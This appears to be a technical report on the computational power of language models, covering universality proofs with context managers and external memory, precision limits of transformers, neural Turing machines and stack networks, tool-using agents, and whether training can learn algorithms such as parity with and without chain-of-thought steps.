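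A manager that keeps the text in a queue, as in a Lag system, lets the model compute much more. If the manager appends one token per step, the text stays as long as the input. Cui and colleagues prove that the system then has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape is limited to a fixed multiple of the input's length. A transformer with a two-token window is enough. If the manager can append up to two tokens per step, the system is universal, by a result of Schuurmans and colleagues.

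| Context manager | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Summarises old text when the window is full | At most a finite automaton |
| Keeps a queue and appends one token per step | A Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input |
| Keeps a queue and appends up to two tokens per step | Universal |

Language models normally generate one token per call, but Cui and colleagues sketch a workaround in which the manager calls the model twice on the same two tokens, with a different control token each time, and moves the window only after the second call.

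A program that drops the oldest text when the window is full also leaves the system a finite automaton, because the next token depends only on the last N tokens. The theorem about Llama 4 therefore doesn't apply to the model as people usually run it, and requires a different, though very simple, program around it. Cui and colleagues deliberately consider only managers that do similarly simple things, and exclude those that can run arbitrary programs.

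### One token matters less in a longer text

Qiao and colleagues ask what one fixed transformer can do if its window always has room for the whole text. They allow any number of intermediate steps and require only that the final answer match a given Turing machine's for every input on which the machine halts.

With fixed precision, the transformer can't correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Consider the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which all have different answers. Because of rounding, the codes that mark relative positions eventually repeat, with some period C. Once a sum is long enough, inserting C more copies of "+ 1" doesn't change the numbers at the model's last position. The model then generates the same text, including the answer, for both sums.

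If the model's numbers have six decimal places, though, the proof applies only after more than a trillion copies of "+ 1". It also assumes that the model handles overflow by setting all attention weights to zero when their total before scaling gets too large. A model that handled overflow differently would need a different argument.

For exact arithmetic, Qiao and colleagues prove a limit on how much one token can matter. If a text has n tokens and the model has L layers, changing one token other than the last changes the model's output scores by at most

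C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is now a constant that depends only on the model.

The reason is that softmax attention gives every position some weight. In the type of transformer Qiao and colleagues study, attention scores stay within fixed bounds regardless of text length, so no position can have more than a constant multiple of the average weight, 1/n. After one layer, the changed token therefore has an effect of at most about 1/n on the last position. In the second layer, the last position also picks up the effect indirectly from all the positions in between. Those contributions add up to roughly (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n, or about (ln n)/n. Each further layer multiplies this by another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also constructed transformers that reach this limit, apart from a constant factor, so the formula can't be improved much in general.

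This rules out doing arithmetic at every length with a fixed margin of confidence. If two long sums differ in one digit and have different answers, the model has to generate different texts for them, so there must be a first token at which the texts diverge. Up to that point, its input is the same in both cases apart from one digit, and its scores for the next token are almost the same. It therefore can't give one token the highest score by a clear margin in the first case and a different token the highest score by a clear margin in the second.

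A model that always picks the highest-scoring token does not need a margin. For such models, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of finding suitable weights, assuming that the weights can vary continuously and that only a few ways of writing out the steps are acceptable. As inputs get longer, the differences between certain output-layer weights must fall within ever narrower intervals, and in the limit the set of suitable weights has zero volume.

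Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these exact-arithmetic results don't carry over to deployed models. At finite precision, the weights have only finitely many possible settings, so if any setting works, the probability of finding it needn't be zero. Rounding also invalidates the bound on one token's influence. A correct answer at finite precision leads by at least the smallest difference the model can represent, and a few extra layers can amplify that lead.

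Even with exact arithmetic, the bound is very weak for deep models. With two layers and a million tokens, the bound is about 14 millionths times C, which could be a serious restriction. With 80 layers, however, (ln n)^79/n grows until the text has about 10^34 tokens and falls below one only at about 10^212. The theorem identifies a tendency of softmax attention to spread its weight thinly across many tokens, but we can't use it to predict how long a text must be before an actual model starts making mistakes.

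Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with exact arithmetic can be universal if there is no condition on its confidence or training.

### Agents that make repeated calls

Fixed precision is enough if the model only has to calculate with a short piece of the text at a time. Qiao and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of agent made of a transformer, a memory and a few tools. The memory holds the tape of a Turing machine, with the machine's current state written between markers at the position of the head. On each cycle, the transformer first reads the whole memory, but only to check whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, one tool finds the markers and passes the symbols next to them to the transformer. The transformer generates the replacement for this short stretch, and another tool puts it into the memory. Each cycle simulates one step of the machine. The context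 window must still have room for the whole memory because of the halting check.

The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine. The transformer contains the rule table of the machine it simulates, so its width grows with the number of states and symbols. A single transformer of fixed size is enough to simulate a universal machine.

Qiao and colleagues also compared single models and agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response. In the agent, the same model first chose the next operation and then calculated it in a separate call, while a program updated the expression but did no arithmetic. At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM 4.5 Air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or slightly worse, because each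 additional call can introduce a mistake.

| GLM 4.5 Air, all lengths | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Wrong calculation or order of operations | 341 | 126 |
| Cut off or badly formatted | 11 | 90 |

The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because the agent could do far more computing. A single model could generate at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could use up to 512 tokens in each call and needed about 60 calls for 30 operators. Few of GLM's single responses were cut off, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

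The experiment doesn't test the theorems. An expression with 30 operators is far shorter than the lengths at which the proofs apply, and a model with better training could presumably do all 1,300 in one response. The results do support the more ordinary claim that these fairly small models make fewer mistakes when they handle one operation at a time.

### Why the proofs don't conflict

The positive and negative theorems reach different conclusions only because their assumptions differ. A system with a fixed total number of bits is a finite automaton, so a universal system must have something that can grow. This can be its numerical precision, its context window, or a string stored outside the model.

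To be universal, a model must be able to find the right place in its stored text as well as add to it. In Qiao and colleagues' theorem about fixed precision, the text can grow without limit, but the model eventually can't distinguish positions well enough to use them.

The positive proofs solve this in different ways. Qiu and colleagues give each position a number with enough bits to identify it, and use hard attention to put all the weight on the right position. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, speed up the constructions that use a fixed number of bits. These need a window as long as the tape, so someone has to choose the window to suit the computation. In lag systems and agents, a program outside the model gives it the symbols it needs to compute the next step.

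| Proof | What the model sees | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | All the text so far | Grows with length | Universal |
| Li and Wang | A window as long as the tape | Fixed | Universal |
| Qiao and colleagues, single model | All the text so far | Fixed | Not universal |
| Qiao and colleagues, single model with a fixed margin | All the text so far | Exact | Not universal |
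| Cui and colleagues, summaries | A fixed window | Fixed | At most a finite automaton |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | The prompt and two symbols of a growing string | Fixed | Universal |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | All of a growing memory to check for halting, and a short piece of it to work out each step | Fixed | Universal |

A fixed model with a finite context window can be universal only if we count an unlimited string outside the window as part of the system. The program that connects the model to the string may be so simple that it only moves the window and appends tokens.

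### A laptop is finite too

One reply to Cui and colleagues is that their standard would disqualify every existing computer, since a laptop with fixed memory is a finite automaton too.

The reply is largely right, because the number of possible states is enormous, as it is for recurrent networks. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so a window of a million tokens holds 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. That is thousands of times less than the memory of a modern laptop, but enough for many useful programs.

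A laptop can overwrite the same two megabytes of memory repeatedly, so its memory doesn't limit how long it can run, but the text in a language model's window only grows. If the model writes one token per step, a window of a million tokens is full after a million steps, even if the algorithm needs to remember only a few numbers. The model can run for longer by summarising its text, but only if the summaries preserve, without error, everything the algorithm needs.

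Laptops and language models can also differ in how they handle added memory. A laptop's processor works the same way with a larger disk. The model in the universal system built on Llama 4 does too, because it receives two symbols at a time however long the string is. But a model that has to use a longer window directly must process positions that it wasn't trained on, and may have too few bits to distinguish them. For proofs that depend on a growing window, the comparison with a laptop therefore assumes that the model would still work with a longer window, which we would need to check for each model.

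### Any rule table in a loop will do

The more damaging objection to Lewandowski and colleagues' result is that it is too easy to get. Their Lag system is universal no matter what applies its rules. At one byte per symbol, a table of all 1,857 rules fits in less than six kilobytes, and a short program that looks up each pair of symbols in the table would apply the rules just as Llama 4 does.

The system prompt already contains the table of rules, so Llama 4 only has to find the right row and copy out the answer. Listing the rules requires at least 11,000 tokens at two tokens per symbol, and the model has to take them into account for every symbol it appends. The result shows that Llama 4 can do exact lookup in a long table, at least for this table and after a search for a prompt that works. That ability is useful but much more limited than planning or reasoning.

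The case of the random networks is similar. The random network does contribute something, because the encoder handles each symbol separately and the network has to combine the two before the decoder sees them. But almost any sufficiently complicated way of mixing two lists of numbers would probably do, and training fitted the encoder and decoder to every rule. No rule was left to test whether the system could generalise, and none was needed.

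A defender could reply that a processor is also just a set of rules applied in a loop to a memory, and nobody thinks processors are trivial. That is a fair point about universality in general. Turing's discovery mattered because a universal system can do a lot with very few rules. But people value processors for their speed and reliability, which the theorem doesn't establish. The Lag system takes about a billion steps to move a head one square to the right on a tape of a thousand squares.

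The result does refute the claim that a fixed model generating text token by token could never support general computation. The way language models generate text therefore doesn't show that they can't reason.

This objection most weakens the inference that failures are failures of prompting. Suppose Llama 4 gives a bad answer when someone asks it in English to plan a delivery route. The theorem guarantees that some input to the universal system would lead to a correct plan. But the input the proof supplies is a route-planning program, translated into symbols for a Turing machine with 15 states. Whoever writes that input must already have the program, and could run it on a laptop in a fraction of a second. The theorem doesn't show that any request in English would get the model to produce the program itself.

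## External memory and tools: what they add, and whose computation it is

The string that lets Llama 4 simulate a universal machine is a very inconvenient memory, because the model has to work through the whole string before it reads the same symbol again. Researchers have designed much more convenient memories. In the 2010s, they mostly tried to build the memory into the network and train the network to use it. Most current systems keep the memory in ordinary text or files, which a program around the model reads and writes.

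### Neural Turing machines

A Turing machine's head is either on a square or not. This is a problem for gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. A slight change usually leaves the head where it was, so it doesn't show where the head should have gone. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) avoids this problem by letting the head be on every square at once, to different degrees.

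Their design has a controller, which is a feedforward or recurrent network, and a memory matrix with N rows, or locations. At each step, the controller gives every location i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If M(i) is the list of numbers at location i, the head reads the mixture

r = w(1)M(1) + w(2)M(2) + … + w(N)M(N).

To write, the controller produces a list e of what to erase and a list a of what to add. Each location then changes to

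M(i)·(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a.

If one memory location has all the weight, reading and writing work as they do in ordinary memory. Spreading the weight over several locations blurs the result a bit, but the result still changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train the whole system.

The controller can choose locations by content or by shift. For content, it produces a key and compares it with every location by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Each location gets a weight proportional to e raised to the power β times its similarity, where β controls how sharp the choice is. For a shift, the controller moves all the weights along by some number of places. Suppose the memory has three locations, the key is (0, 1) and β is 3:

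| Location | Contents | Similarity to the key | Weight by content | Weight after a shift of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.909 |

The key finds location 2, and the shift moves the head to location 3. The head then reads (−0.864, 0.045), which is close to the (−1, 0) stored there. A gate also lets the controller ignore the key and shift the previous step's weights instead, so it can work through a list one location at a time, whatever the list contains.

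The shifts can also be blurred. If the controller gives the intended shift a weight of 0.8 and the shifts on either side 0.1 each, then after ten steps only 29 percent of the weight is on the correct location. Graves and colleagues therefore added a sharpening step, which raises every weight to a power and rescales the results. With a power of three, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

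### What the networks learned

In the copying task, the network received a list of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it from memory. Graves and colleagues compared their design with an LSTM, the recurrent network that can count, and tested some tasks beyond the training lengths:

| Task | Training | Longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a list | 1 to 20 vectors | Very few mistakes at 30 and 50, more at 120 |
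| Copy a list several times | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 copies | Longer lists almost perfect, but the network lost count of the copies |
| Given one item, recall the next | 2 to 6 items | Nearly perfect at 12 items |
| Sort by priority | 20 vectors, of which the network returned the top 16 | None reported |

On the copying task, the LSTM failed soon after 20 vectors, whereas the neural Turing machine could copy a list of 120 with a few small errors and one larger one, a repeated vector that pushed everything after it back by one place. When Graves and colleagues looked at the memory, they saw the network write each vector to the next location, jump back to the start, and read the locations in order, as a programmer would. The network had 128 locations, and on longer lists it wrapped round and overwrote the beginning. Training had therefore produced a rule that worked up to the size of the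 memory, about six times the longest training example.

The evidence for sorting is weaker. The network seemed to calculate a location for each vector from its priority, using a roughly linear formula, and then read the locations in order. This method suits priorities that are spread evenly over a known range, as they were here, but it isn't a general sorting algorithm. Without tests on longer lists, we can't tell how long a list the network could have sorted.

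A neural Turing machine does not record which memory locations are free, and it loses the order of its writes if it jumps to a new location. Its successor, the differentiable neural computer, addressed both problems. It records how much each location is in use, can free locations it no longer needs, and links locations in the order it wrote to them (Wayne and Graves, 2016, *Differentiable neural computers*).

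They trained it on randomly generated networks of points, then gave it a list of the connections in the London Underground. It could answer questions such as where someone ends up after one stop on the Central line from Bond Street, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Takes a Trip on the London Underground* reports that it was right 98.8 percent of the time after training. That is its average on route-following questions in the last lesson of its training. The best LSTM never got past the first lesson, where it averaged 37 percent.

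*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), which introduced the system, describes such tasks as inaccessible to networks without an external memory they can read and write. That now looks too strong, because a transformer can keep the map in its context window and write down each station it passes without overwriting anything. But the experiment showed that a network could learn a procedure separately from the facts it applies to.

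### Stacks that a network can learn to use

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used stacks, which are simpler. Their network gives each operation a weight, and the new top of the stack is

(push weight × new value) + (pop weight × second item).

If the push weight is 0.9, the pop weight is 0.1, the new value is 1 and the second item on the stack is 0, then the new top item is 0.9. The stack can grow on demand, unlike the memory of a neural Turing machine.

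They trained networks to predict strings such as some number n of a's followed by n b's, with n below 20, and tested them up to 60. A network that had only memorised the training lengths would score about 33 percent:

| Pattern | LSTM | Stacks | Stacks with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's, n d's | 68.3% | 100% | 100% |
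| n a's, 2n b's | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, m b's, n + m c's | 100% | 43.3% | 100% |

In the last row, the soft operations left small errors that built up over long strings. Rounding each operation to a definite push or pop after training fixed this. The LSTM scored well, as we would expect from a network that can count, and Joulin and Mikolov thought more tuning would get it to 100 percent on every row. The stacks made a clearer difference when the network had to remember a sequence of symbols and repeat it in reverse. The stack network generalised to longer sequences on this task, but the LSTM did not seem to.

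Gradient descent alone often failed to find these solutions. For the harder tasks, Joulin and Mikolov restarted training from many random settings and kept the best result. They also chose only patterns in which each symbol takes a single step to predict, which ruled out sorting.

### Why transformers displaced them

Neural Turing machines were hard to reproduce. Graves and colleagues did not publish their code, and Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven public attempts at an implementation. In three, the gradients sometimes became invalid numbers and training failed. Some of the trouble came from the memory's starting values. Five of the seven filled the memory with random numbers at the start, and when Collier and Beel tried this, the network failed to learn the copying task in the time allowed. When they filled the memory with the constant 0.000001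 instead, it learned about as fast as Graves and colleagues had reported.

*Neural Turing Machines* (Aleš, 2016) gives two more general reasons. Training by gradient descent involves tracing each error back through every step the network took, so training on a long sequence is like training a very deep network. The network also reads and writes its whole memory at every step, which takes a lot of computing resources when the memory is large. Later versions accessed only a few locations per step and needed up to a thousand times less time and memory, so resource use alone doesn't explain why the designs fell out of use.

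Networks with rewritable external memory weren't widely adopted, probably mainly because they can't process a training text in parallel. What the network reads at step 500 may depend on what it wrote at step 499, so a computer has to go through the steps in order. A transformer's attention works almost exactly like addressing by content, since it also compares a query with stored keys and returns a weighted mixture of stored values. But each position stores its keys and values once and never changes them, so a computer can process all the positions in a training text together.

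StackTrans, a recent design, puts a soft stack between the layers of a transformer. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (Salishev, 2026) reports that it recovered parallel training by running the stack through the layers separately at each token, instead of from one token to the next. The stack also has a small fixed size. Either choice limits it to a fixed number of possible states, so it can't serve as an unlimited memory. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's speculation about designs that are easy to run in parallel.

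### A language model as the processor

Memory can also be added without changing the network, by keeping it in an ordinary program. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans did this with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. The memory was a Python dictionary, which stores each piece of text under a name. Each cell of a Turing machine's tape was stored under its position, and another entry held the position of the head.

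The machine had 15 states and two symbols, and Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state. The prompt for state A amounts to this: the result is "write 0, move right, go to state B"; if the current symbol is 1, the result is instead "write 1, move right, go to state A"; print the result. Every step of the Turing machine takes one trip round a loop:

| Part of the loop | What carries it out |
|---|---|
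| Fetch the prompt for the current state | Python program |
| Look up the symbol under the head and paste it into the prompt | Python program |
| Decide which of the two results applies and print it | Language model |
| Store the new symbol, move the head and select the next prompt | Python program |

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F does the same for both symbols, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans set the temperature to zero, ran all 29 and printed every output in the paper, and all were correct. So if the dictionary matches the Turing machine's tape before a step, it also matches after the step, and the system simulates the machine for as long as it runs.

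Schuurmans wanted to be sure the universality didn't come from the Python program, so the program finds and replaces text using only simple patterns that a finite automaton could handle. It also adds and subtracts one to keep track of the head, which a finite automaton can do digit by digit.

Still, the model's share of the work is very small. Its prompt always contains the correct answer, and in 28 of the 29 cases it only has to choose between two results. The prompt also begins with worked examples of such choices, which include 13 of the 29 cases with their answers. The proof is valid regardless, because it only requires correct outputs. For the same reason, it would work just as well with a 29-row table in place of the model, much as a table of 1,857 rules could replace Llama 4.

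Even this was difficult for language models at the time. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed and that the prompts had to be terse. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if X, then Y, otherwise Z", so every prompt uses "if" without an "otherwise". A machine with six states and four symbols would have needed three conditions per state, which Schuurmans could not get to work without adding extra states.

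Schuurmans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the need for external parsers weakened this result, and their string-based construction showed that a language model can do without them. External memory such as the dictionary isn't necessary for universality, but it can make a computation feasible. If the tape is in a dictionary, moving the head takes one call to the model. If it is in a string that the model reads from one end, the model has to go through the whole string about twice to move the head left, and many more times to move it right.

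### What the memory has to allow

A large store is not enough if the model can't get at what it needs. Salishev considers a system that keeps all its text but can only add new blocks at the end, while the model sees a fixed number of the newest ones. Each new block pushes an older one out of sight for good, so the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton, however much text it accumulates. (The string-based system escapes this because its window moves through the oldest text.)

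Without changing the model, Salishev then adds one operation, which deletes the newest block and brings the previous one back into view. This turns the text into a stack. With one stack, the system can match nested brackets of any depth, which parsing a programming language requires. With two stacks, it is universal, because they can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction.

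*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) assumes a more flexible memory, divided into blocks that each have an address. To simulate one step of a Turing machine, the system fetches the block under the head, changes a symbol and puts the block back. The work per step depends on the size of a block, not the length of the tape. Chen and Liu describe this theorem as a restatement of earlier universality results that makes the assumptions and the resources required explicit.

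The most important assumption is that the system can always fetch the block at a given address. An ordinary database can do this, but many language-model systems search by similarity of meaning, which Chen and Liu note is a different kind of retrieval. An approximate search may be fine for finding a relevant document, but it is too unreliable to serve as a Turing machine's tape. If a search found the right block 99 percent of the time and its errors were independent, the chance of a thousand correct fetches in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

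Most of Chen and Liu's paper is about what to keep in the context window. They treat the window like a computer's cache and propose a small network, separate from the language model, that decides which blocks to keep, remove or fetch in advance. If future requests were known and did not depend on these decisions, the best policy would be to remove the block whose next use is furthest away. In practice, what a model needs next depends partly on what it has just seen. If a task needs more blocks at once than the window can hold, any policy will keep removing blocks and fetching them again. Chen and Liu tested their bounds only on artificial sequences of requests, so they have not shown that such a network would improve an actual agent.

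### What current agents use

An agent is a system that acts, observes the results and adjusts what it does next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness. The harness is the code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle without a person stepping in. It includes what this report has called the context manager.

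Current products combine several kinds of memory and tools. Cui and colleagues mention summaries in coding assistants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, external storage that the model can search, and tool calls in GPT, Claude and Gemini. They add quite different things to a model:

| Part | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Files and notes | The model writes text to storage and later reads some of it back | Working memory that can grow and change |
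| Document search | The harness copies relevant passages into the window | More input, but nowhere to keep intermediate results |
| Code execution | The model writes a program and an interpreter runs it | A universal computer, whatever the model contributes |
| Subagents | The model hands part of a task to another call with its own window | More windows, and less clutter in each |

Salishev proves that a team of subagents of any fixed size is still only a finite automaton if the agents can only add text, pass it on and copy what is visible. They become more powerful if they can reopen old text, write to shared files or create new subagents without limit. However, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A window of a million tokens can hold far more open brackets than any real program has, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such a team to fail at parsing ordinary code.

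In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the agent beat the single model by 18 to 35 percentage points on the longest sums. Its tools did no arithmetic, so the gain came from dividing the work into steps and keeping the expression outside the model. Of the 126 mathematical errors that GLM 4.5 Air made as an agent, 60 were in choosing the next operation and 66 in carrying it out. An agent that could run code would pass the whole expression to an interpreter and avoid nearly all of these errors, but the experiment would then mostly measure how well the model copies a sum.

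### Whose computation it is

A language model with a Python interpreter can multiply two thousand-digit numbers exactly. Sceptics say this does not give the model the ability to multiply, any more than building aircraft gave humans the ability to fly. The interpreter does the multiplying, and would do it just as well for anyone who typed the same line. This concern is why Schuurmans restricted the Python program to simple pattern matching, and why Cui and colleagues exclude context managers that can run arbitrary code.

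The usual reply is that people use tools too. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, and we still say that the person did the calculation. Turing modelled computation on a person writing on paper. On this view, needing external memory is normal for a general-purpose computer.

This reply works well for memory but less well for interpreters. Someone who multiplies on paper still carries out every step, while someone who uses a calculator doesn't. To assign credit, we have to ask separately where the method came from, where the intermediate results are, and what carries out the steps:

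| System | Source of the method | Intermediate results | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing machine copying a list | Training | Memory matrix | The network |
| Universal machine of Schuurmans | A known Turing machine, written out as prompts | Python dictionary | Language model and Python program |
| Arithmetic agent of Qiao and colleagues | The designers' loop and the model's choices | Stored expression | Mostly the language model |
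| Coding agent | The language model | Computer's memory | The interpreter |

To see what a model contributes, we can replace it with something trivial and check what is lost. In Schuurmans's system, a 29-row table would do the same job. Suppose instead that someone asks a coding agent for the cheapest delivery route between 40 towns, and the agent writes a route-planning program and runs it. No small table could replace this model, because nobody has written down in advance what the user will ask for. Without the interpreter, the model would have to work through the program's steps itself, which would be slow and error-prone. The model does the programming and leaves the calculating to the interpreter, as a human programmer does with a computer.

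The aircraft analogy therefore fits well when a model only passes a sum to a calculator, but slightly less well when the model writes its own programs, since its role is then closer to an engineer's than a passenger's.

The view that a computation belongs to the model only if it happens inside the network is also hard to defend. Sah added arithmetic circuits to two language models, but the models did not learn arithmetic from the circuits, just as they would not have learned it from a calculator. If the question is what training achieved, neither the circuits nor the calculator should count, even though the circuits are inside the network.

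A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, however, should cover the systems that people will use. Someone in 1900 could have correctly calculated that human muscles are too weak for flight, but it would not have followed that people would never cross the Atlantic by air. Similarly, the TC0 bound on a single forward pass may be correct without limiting an agent that can write and run code.

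The sceptics' point matters more for tasks that the model can't hand over to a program. Suppose a company wants an agent to read 10,000 complaint letters and decide which are justified. A program can open each letter, record the decision and make sure none is missed. But unless someone can write down exact rules for deciding, the model has to make all 10,000 judgements itself, and a better interpreter won't improve them.

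## The case from learnability: which algorithms training finds

Most of the universality proofs use weights that people designed. A language model gets its weights from training, which may never find the ones that a proof shows to exist. People who stress learnability mostly accept these proofs but object to using them to predict what trained models can do, because a trained model can run only the algorithms that its training found.

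### A function that is easy to express and hard to learn

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A finite automaton with two states can compute it, and so can a recurrent network that flips one bit of memory whenever it reads a 1. For strings of a given length, a shallow transformer can compute it in one pass. Attention that weights every position equally gives the fraction of ones, and a small feedforward network converts that fraction to the parity.

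Suppose someone secretly picks 32 of 64 positions and labels random 64-bit strings with the parity of the bits in those positions. The learner gets only the strings and their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings.

Gradient descent needs partly correct solutions to have lower error than wrong ones, and on parity they don't. A learner that has found 31 of the 32 positions is missing one bit, which is 1 half the time, so its predictions are right half the time, no better than chance. Any two different sets of positions give the same label on exactly half of all strings, so a learner's accuracy doesn't show when it is close to the right set.

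Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a bound in 2017. If there are N candidate functions and any two of them agree on exactly half the inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on which candidate is correct has a mean square of at most F²/N, where F is a limit on the size of the network's own gradients. Choosing 32 positions out of 64 gives about 1.8 × 10^18 candidates, so this part is typically no more than about a billionth of F. The rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, about one part in 17 million, is enough to hide it.

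*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the bound to finite training sets. It applies to methods that use slightly inaccurate gradients averaged over all the examples, and the proof lets an adversary choose the inaccuracies. Other methods can do much better. Each labelled string is a linear equation about the secret positions, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, can find them from slightly more than 64 examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that a neural network can learn parity efficiently if it trains on individual examples instead of averages, though their network was specially constructed. So the examples contain enough information to find the positions, but the usual kind of training can't extract it.

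### Showing the steps

Kim and Suzuki then added intermediate steps to the training data. They combined the 32 secret bits in pairs, then combined the 16 results in pairs, and so on until only the answer remained. This takes 31 steps, including the answer, and each step depends on only two earlier values.

This makes the right pair easy to find. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Multiplying the correct two bits by the target value gives +1 in every example, so the total over 100,000 examples is 100,000. For a wrong pair, the product is +1 or −1 at random, so the total is typically within a few hundred of zero. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single gradient update is enough to learn all the steps if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the input length.

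They also trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits:

| Training | Result with 32 secret positions |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | No better than guessing, even with more layers |
| All steps, with the model building on its own earlier steps | Learned some steps, but the final answer stayed at chance |
| All steps, with the correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |
| All steps, with a filter that blanks out later steps until the model has learned the earlier ones | Solved, one level at a time |

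The feedforward part of these transformers could already turn the average of two bits into their parity, so training only had to determine which bits the model attends to. This makes learning in one update less impressive, but the model trained on answers alone had the same built-in feedforward part and still failed.

### Malach's theorem and its catch

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a much more general result: for any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a training set from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate that function. This kind of model is extremely simple. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far, then picks the token with the highest score. In one step it can't even compute the parity of two bits.

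The proof translates the Turing machine into a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. The training text lists the output of every gate in order, so each token is a simple function of earlier ones. Learning the whole computation then splits into many linear problems, which standard methods solve efficiently.

Malach's theorem requires the training text to contain all the intermediate results, so whoever prepares it must already have a program for the function. The theorem therefore shows that training can copy an algorithm from worked examples, but it doesn't show that training can discover one. The predictor also has separate weights for each position in the text, so what it learns about short calculations doesn't carry over to longer ones.

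Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function needs its length complexity, and shows that one can trade it against the difficulty of learning. For the parity of any set of positions in a 64-bit string, the learner could combine two values at each step or many more:

| Values combined per step | Steps | Sets of up to that many bits, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 21 | About 680,000 |
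| 8 | 9 | About 5.1 billion |
| 64 | 1 | About 1.8 × 10^19 |

The last column is roughly how much work gradient-based methods need to learn a step. Leaving out steps saves text but soon makes learning infeasible.

Malach also trained a 775-million-weight network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using fully worked examples. It got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 percent for GPT-4. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from a particular design. His other experiment supports this less well, because a linear model with 162 million weights wrote short stories that GPT-4 graded slightly below those of a transformer with about one million. Even if a simple design can learn nearly anything in principle, it may need a hundred times as many weights as a transformer.

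### Learning from answers and learning from steps

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate weights for each step with one rule used at every step, as in actual language models. They asked how many examples a learner needs if the rule runs for T steps, and compared training on the final token with training on the whole chain.

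The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of possible rules is. The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. If training shows only final answers, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to the VC dimension times T, the number of steps. If it shows every step, Joshi and colleagues proved that a factor of log T is enough, and Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since proved that the number need not grow with T. This makes sense because a chain of a thousand steps contains a thousand examples of the same rule in use, while a yes-or-no answer is a single bit.

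The difficulty of learning from answers doesn't depend only on the length of the chain, though. Hanneke and colleagues show that it can grow with length at almost any rate between none and linear, depending on the class of rules. They also prove that no measure like the VC dimension can separate the classes where it grows more slowly than T from the rest. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result for a learner that gets feedback after every prediction. If the learner is given only final answers, its number of mistakes can increase with the length of the chain, but for a broad class of rules, giving it the steps as well removes this increase.

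The amount of computation needed is a more serious obstacle than the number of examples. Joshi and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no method can learn even simple linear rules from final answers in polynomial time. With all the steps available, learning these rules takes only polynomial time. Their hardness proof uses threshold circuits of fixed depth, the kind that define TC0. An efficient method for learning such circuits from inputs and outputs could be used to break RSA encryption, among other things. So although a single pass through a transformer is probably too weak for some everyday tasks, a wide enough transformer can represent functions that it could not feasibly learn from answers alone. Some critics of AI have used hardness results of this kind to argue that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, which is a much larger claim.

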